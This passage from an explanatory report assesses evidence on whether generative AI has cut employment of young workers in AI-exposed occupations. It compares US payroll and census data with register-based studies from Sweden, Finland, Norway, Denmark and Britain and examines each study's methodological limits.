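In the second situation, AI changes where juniors work but not how many have jobs. In the third, total junior employment falls by 11 percent, and the comparison cannot show whether the 10 percent decline common to all firms came from a general slowdown or from AI. Adopters could also win customers from other firms, which would then cut their own junior hiring. That would narrow the gap between the two groups even though AI had eliminated more junior jobs.

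If only adopters changed their behaviour, the loss would be about 1 percent of all junior jobs in the sample. Even if all those jobs were in highly exposed occupations, they would make up only about 4 percent of exposed junior jobs. The payroll data show a 19 percent shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations. The two figures cover different workers and dates, but the gap is large. AI could explain most of the shortfall only if it also reduced junior hiring at many firms that never advertised for anyone to introduce it.

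## Checking the result in population data and other countries

Neither the workers at ADP's client firms nor the people whose online profiles Revelio collects are a random sample of the workforce. A fall in employment among young people in these data could mean that they lost jobs or that they took jobs the data do not include.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned that jobs for young workers may have shifted to firms outside their payroll sample. Suppose 200 young people work in AI-exposed jobs, 100 at sampled firms and 100 elsewhere. If the sampled firms cut their number to 81 while start-ups and small firms outside the sample raise theirs to 119, the sample shows a 19 percent fall even though 200 young people still have exposed jobs. Ruling out such a shift would require frequent records of every worker's job, age and occupation. American sources each lack at least one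 of these, while the Nordic countries keep registers that come close.

### The payroll gap in a national survey

The Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey records age and occupation for a sample of the whole population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the payroll data for 2022 to 2024, averaging the monthly payroll data over each year to match the survey. The table gives employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

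| Sector | ADP | Survey | 95% range for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

Across all sectors, the survey gap is one-sixth the size of the payroll gap and statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's exclusion of part-time workers does not explain the difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues limited the survey to full-time civilian employees, the gap was −1.9 points.

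In professional, information and financial services, the ADP data and the survey nearly agree. This is the best evidence that the fall among young office workers extends beyond ADP's clients, although the survey's estimate has a wide range.

The largest disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing much faster in exposed jobs. Some of that may come from the survey's weights, which set how many people each respondent represents. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration when it set the 2024 weights, so it advises users to compare percentages rather than totals where they can, but employment growth is a change in totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the national gap grew from −2.2 to −4.7 points, and the gap in education, health and public administration shrank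 by 13 points, to about +11.

Unweighted counts are also imperfect because they change whenever a different mix of households answers the survey. Even so, the national gap in these counts is about a third of the payroll figure. The comparison stops in 2024, so it does not test the later widening of the payroll gap to about 20 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their estimates to the whole economy, and judging by these numbers, that warning matters a great deal outside white-collar industries.

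### Employer records for the whole United States

American employers file wage records with their state every quarter. The Census Bureau links these records through Social Security numbers, so researchers can follow people from one employer to the next. The records arrive after four to six months and include each worker's industry but not their occupation, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

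The records don't list occupations, so Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* sorts combinations of industry and state into fifths by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, hires of 22-to-24-year-olds dropped as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT and stayed low. Employment in that age group fell by 12 percent over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustments, but remained stable in less exposed industries. The records cover nearly all employers, so young workers moving from large firms to start-ups in the same industry and state cannot explain the fall.

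The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk, so the recovery need not mean that entry-level openings have come back. If employers with 100 young workers hire 20 a quarter, the rate is 20 percent. If they later have 88 young workers and hire 17.6, the rate is still 20 percent, but they are hiring 12 percent fewer people.

Tucker also estimated how much of the decline interest rates could explain. Industries with high AI exposure did not respond unusually strongly to unexpected changes in Federal Reserve policy. Such changes up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of the relative fall in young employment through mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points. This estimate leaves out any hiring cuts that employers made in response to expected rate rises.

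A drop this immediate is more consistent with employers anticipating AI than with employers already using it. Tucker's triple differences also show some earlier shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic, which could reflect remote work or rising education levels in exposed jobs. But job gains and backfill hires (hires to replace people who leave) fell abruptly at ChatGPT's release relative to older workers in the same industries.

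Measuring AI exposure by industry counts a bank's young security guards as exposed and a builder's young bookkeepers as unexposed, which would dilute any effect of AI on particular occupations. A slump in one industry could also look like an effect of exposure. Tucker found the link between exposure and fewer young hires in most sectors, so a slump confined to technology is a poor explanation.

*Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a summary from the Federal Reserve System, reports a similar pattern by occupation. Employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, mainly because fewer people moved directly from outside the workforce into jobs. Layoffs and greater difficulty finding work among the unemployed played little part. This would help explain why Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment, since people who go directly from college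 to a job never count as unemployed.

### Sweden's decline since 2024

Every Swedish employer reports its salary payments to the tax agency each month. Lodefalk and colleagues used these reports from January 2019 to June 2025, for employers with at least five workers. The reports show workers' ages, unlike the job adverts, which mostly followed interest rates. Within each employer, they compared the number of workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the number in the other three quarters, separately for each age group. This comparison, like the within-firm payroll estimates, controls for anything that affects a whole employer in a given month.

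For ages 22 to 25, the gap stayed near zero through 2023. It reached −2.9 percent in the first half of 2024 and −5.5 percent in the first half of 2025, relative to the first half of 2022.

| Age | Relative change in exposed jobs by early 2025 |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −5.5% |
| 26–30 | −4.9% |
| 31–34 | −1.3% |
| 35–40 | −0.9% |
| 41–49 | −0.4% |
| 50 and over | +1.3% |

The start date matches the American payroll data, in which the within-firm decline became significant only in 2024. Every age group fails the test for parallel trends, but the late fall among young workers was well above the largest earlier deviation in any group, which was 1.6 points. The earlier trend could account for the 1.3-point gain that Lodefalk and colleagues found among workers over 50. Exposed jobs had already been gaining workers of that age by about 0.3 points every half-year, and six more half-years at that pace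 would have added 1.9 points.

A bigger worry is the occupation data. Employers report occupations in a separate yearly register, and the latest version available to Lodefalk and colleagues was for 2023. About 10 percent of workers had no occupation code through 2023, but the share rose to 15 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. The regression leaves these workers out, and many of them are new entrants, the group whose hiring is in question.

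Lodefalk and colleagues play down the problem because only 13 percent of young people who first appeared in 2023 were in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 28 percent of all workers. The more relevant comparison is with other workers of the same age, who probably also hold fewer exposed jobs than the workforce as a whole. Lodefalk and colleagues also say that their main results are strongest in 2023, when the codes were most complete, but their own estimates for that year are close to zero.

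Outdated codes could distort the result more than missing ones. Someone who worked in a shop as a student in 2023 and joined a bank as an analyst in 2024 still counts as a shop worker in 2025. The bank appears to have one fewer young person in exposed work and one more in less exposed work. Errors of this kind would enlarge the measured effect, although Lodefalk and colleagues write that they would shrink it.

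These errors would begin in 2024 and be most common among people in their twenties, who are moving from student jobs into careers. The estimated decline also begins in 2024 and has much the same age profile. The raw number of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 44 percent between October 2022 and early 2025, compared with 11 percent in less exposed ones. Lodefalk and colleagues accept that gaps in the codes explain part of the drop since 2024. Some of the decline may well be real, and rerunning the estimates with the 2024 and 2025 occupation registers would show how much.

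The 5.5 percent figure is also hard to compare with American ones. About 70 percent of the Swedish data points for this age group are zeros, because the employer had no young workers in that exposure quarter in that month. The regression uses ln(workers + 1) to keep these zeros. Suppose they stay at zero, and the other 30 percent of groups start with six young workers each and lose a fifth of them. The average change is then 0.3 × (ln 5.8 − ln 7) = −0.056. An estimate of −5.5 percent could therefore mean a fall of about 20 percent at the employers that have such workers. Including the zeros in this way may make the Swedish decline look too small, although the outdated codes may make it look too large.

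### Finland and Norway

*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) repeats the Stanford analysis with Finland's national income register, using the same β score, division into fifths and within-firm Poisson regression. The data cover private employers up to September 2025, with an average of 1.29 million people a month.

Finnish data show no relative employment loss among young workers in AI-exposed jobs. If anything, employment in the early-career groups rose in the more exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of 26-to-30-year-olds declined after 2022, but by a similar amount in high- and low-exposure jobs. The share of Claude use that automates tasks predicts the steepest losses for young Americans, but it made no difference in Finland. Pay did not diverge between more and less exposed jobs either.

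The within-firm regression includes only firms with at least ten employees in each age group every month, so its results apply to large employers. But the simple headcounts cover the whole private sector and show the same pattern.

The contrast between Finland and Sweden is striking because the two neighbours have similar institutions, but the study designs also differ. The Swedish employment estimates use the DAIOE index, compare the top quarter of occupations with all the others, and include public employers. The choice of index changed the Swedish results for job adverts, so it could also affect the results for employment.

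Norway's registers also show little. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied everyone in work from 2015 to March 2025 using three methods:

- **Within firms:** they compared more and less exposed jobs at the same employer, as the Stanford and Swedish studies do.
- **Synthetic difference-in-differences:** they compared exposed occupations with a weighted mix of other occupations, chosen to have followed a similar path before ChatGPT.
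- **Shift-share:** they compared firms whose mix of jobs made them more or less exposed.

The estimates for young workers were negative but small and statistically insignificant. Facius and Iacono then repeated the second method with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT. In most age groups, the false date produced larger estimates than the true one, which suggests that a decline that began before the release explains at least part of the apparent effect. Their data begin seven years before the release, so they can detect such trends better than the Swedish or Finnish researchers, whose records start in 2019.

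*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses more recent Norwegian data. It found that between October 2022 and February 2026, private-sector employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. That rules out a large overall loss, but it is weak evidence about beginners because the data cover workers of all ages.

Young people can do badly in the job market even when there is no difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) reports that the unemployment gap between young people and the wider workforce has been growing across member countries, especially for graduates, and that the trend began before large language models. It points to fixed-term contracts and limited experience, which make young workers vulnerable whenever hiring slows.

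### Denmark and Britain

Most of these studies infer AI's effect from how exposed an occupation is. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, instead surveyed Danish workers about their chatbot use. The survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and used differences in employers' chatbot policies as a source of variation.

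*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), the updated version of the study, rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers did create new tasks, such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems. Some workers who adopted chatbots also moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few did so to raise average pay.

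The earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also finds no detectable effect on early-career jobs. This matters because the 2 percent limit applies to all staff combined. If juniors work 10 percent of a workplace's hours and it employs 15 percent fewer of them, total hours fall by only 1.5 percent, which is too little for the study to rule out.

According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's account of the study, employment of early-career workers fell in Denmark's AI-exposed occupations, much as in the American data, but the workplaces that adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of targeted substitution, in which firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. It also conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's results for American firms, although they identify adopters by job ads for AI specialists, a bigger commitment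 than encouraging staff to use a chatbot.

The Danish comparison may be too weak a test to show much of an effect, because it compares workplaces with some AI use to workplaces with more, and daily use was uncommon in both. According to the same account, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots for work where the employer did nothing to promote them, and 6 percent used them daily. Where employers encouraged use, the figures were 75 and 11 percent. Like other comparisons of adopters, the study also cannot detect changes that every workplace made.

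Britain looks more like the United States. Klein Teeselink's 2025 study combined LinkedIn profiles with Lightcast adverts and found that firms more exposed to language models cut junior positions, while senior roles hardly changed. The size of the effect is less clear, because Kauhanen and Rouvinen report it as a 0.4 percent reduction in junior positions for each standard deviation of exposure, while Lodefalk and colleagues report it as a 5.8 percent fall. At the first rate, a 5.8 percent fall would require a difference in exposure of more than 14 standard deviations, so the two figures must describe different comparisons. The British data have the same limits as the American résumé and advert data.

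### What could explain the differences

The table sets out the results from records that cover all or nearly all employees.

| Country | Data end | Young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mid-2025 | 12 percent fall, measured by industry instead of occupation |
| Sweden | June 2025 | 5.5 percent relative fall, with uncertain occupation codes |
| Finland | September 2025 | No relative fall |
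| Norway | March 2025 | Small negative estimates, not statistically significant |
| Denmark | About the end of 2024 | Employment fell, but not because of workplaces that adopted chatbots |

Low use of AI does not explain the results in Finland and Norway. In 2025, 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, compared with an EU average of 15 percent, according to NTNU's *AI is not displacing young job seekers*. Official Finnish figures put the share at 37 percent of employed people, and an American survey that Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite found 36 percent of adults in December 2025. The survey questions differ, but none of the results suggests that Finland and Norway are far behind the United States. However, Finnish use had nearly doubled from 20 percent in 2024, so an effect that takes a year or two to appear would not yet be in the data.

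Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that job protection may help explain why results differ between countries. It is weakest in the United States and close to the OECD average in Finland, where firms may prefer to retrain staff or let numbers fall as people leave. But the American loss came from reduced hiring, which laws against dismissal do not prevent. Kauhanen and Rouvinen also acknowledge that Denmark has weak protection, yet AI adopters there did not cut staff as American adopters did. In Sweden, job protection could have the opposite effect, because the rules favour long-serving staff when employers make cuts, which could shift losses onto the young even without AI.

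Nordic graduates also start their careers later. More than 90 percent of Americans who enter a bachelor's programme do so straight after school, compared with 20 percent of Finns, and the median Swedish graduate is 27 or 28. A Nordic sample aged 22 to 25 therefore includes many students in side jobs, and a loss of graduate openings to AI should show up mostly at ages 26 to 30. In Finland, however, the number of workers in that age group fell about equally in jobs more and less exposed to AI.

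The American estimate may be too high for the country as a whole. The Census Bureau's survey is compatible with small losses like those in Norway. If so, much of the apparent difference between the United States and the Nordic countries is a difference between ADP's clients and other employers. The main evidence against this explanation is the 12 percent fall that Tucker found, because it comes from data on nearly all employers.

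Industry mix could reconcile some of these numbers. In the American survey, young workers in exposed jobs fared differently across sectors, so a country with many of its exposed jobs in schools, hospitals and government could show almost no national gap even if its banks and software firms had stopped hiring beginners. This cannot explain the Finnish result, which covers only private employers.

Some of the change may come from young people's choices. In a Swiss study that Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe, Goller and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, young people searched less for apprenticeships in occupations that require strong language and cognitive skills. The number of apprenticeship contracts did not fall at first, but occupations exposed to AI, such as commercial work, attracted weaker applicants. Where people choose an occupation in their teens, as they do in Switzerland,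 fear of AI could reduce the number entering exposed occupations before employers cut any jobs.
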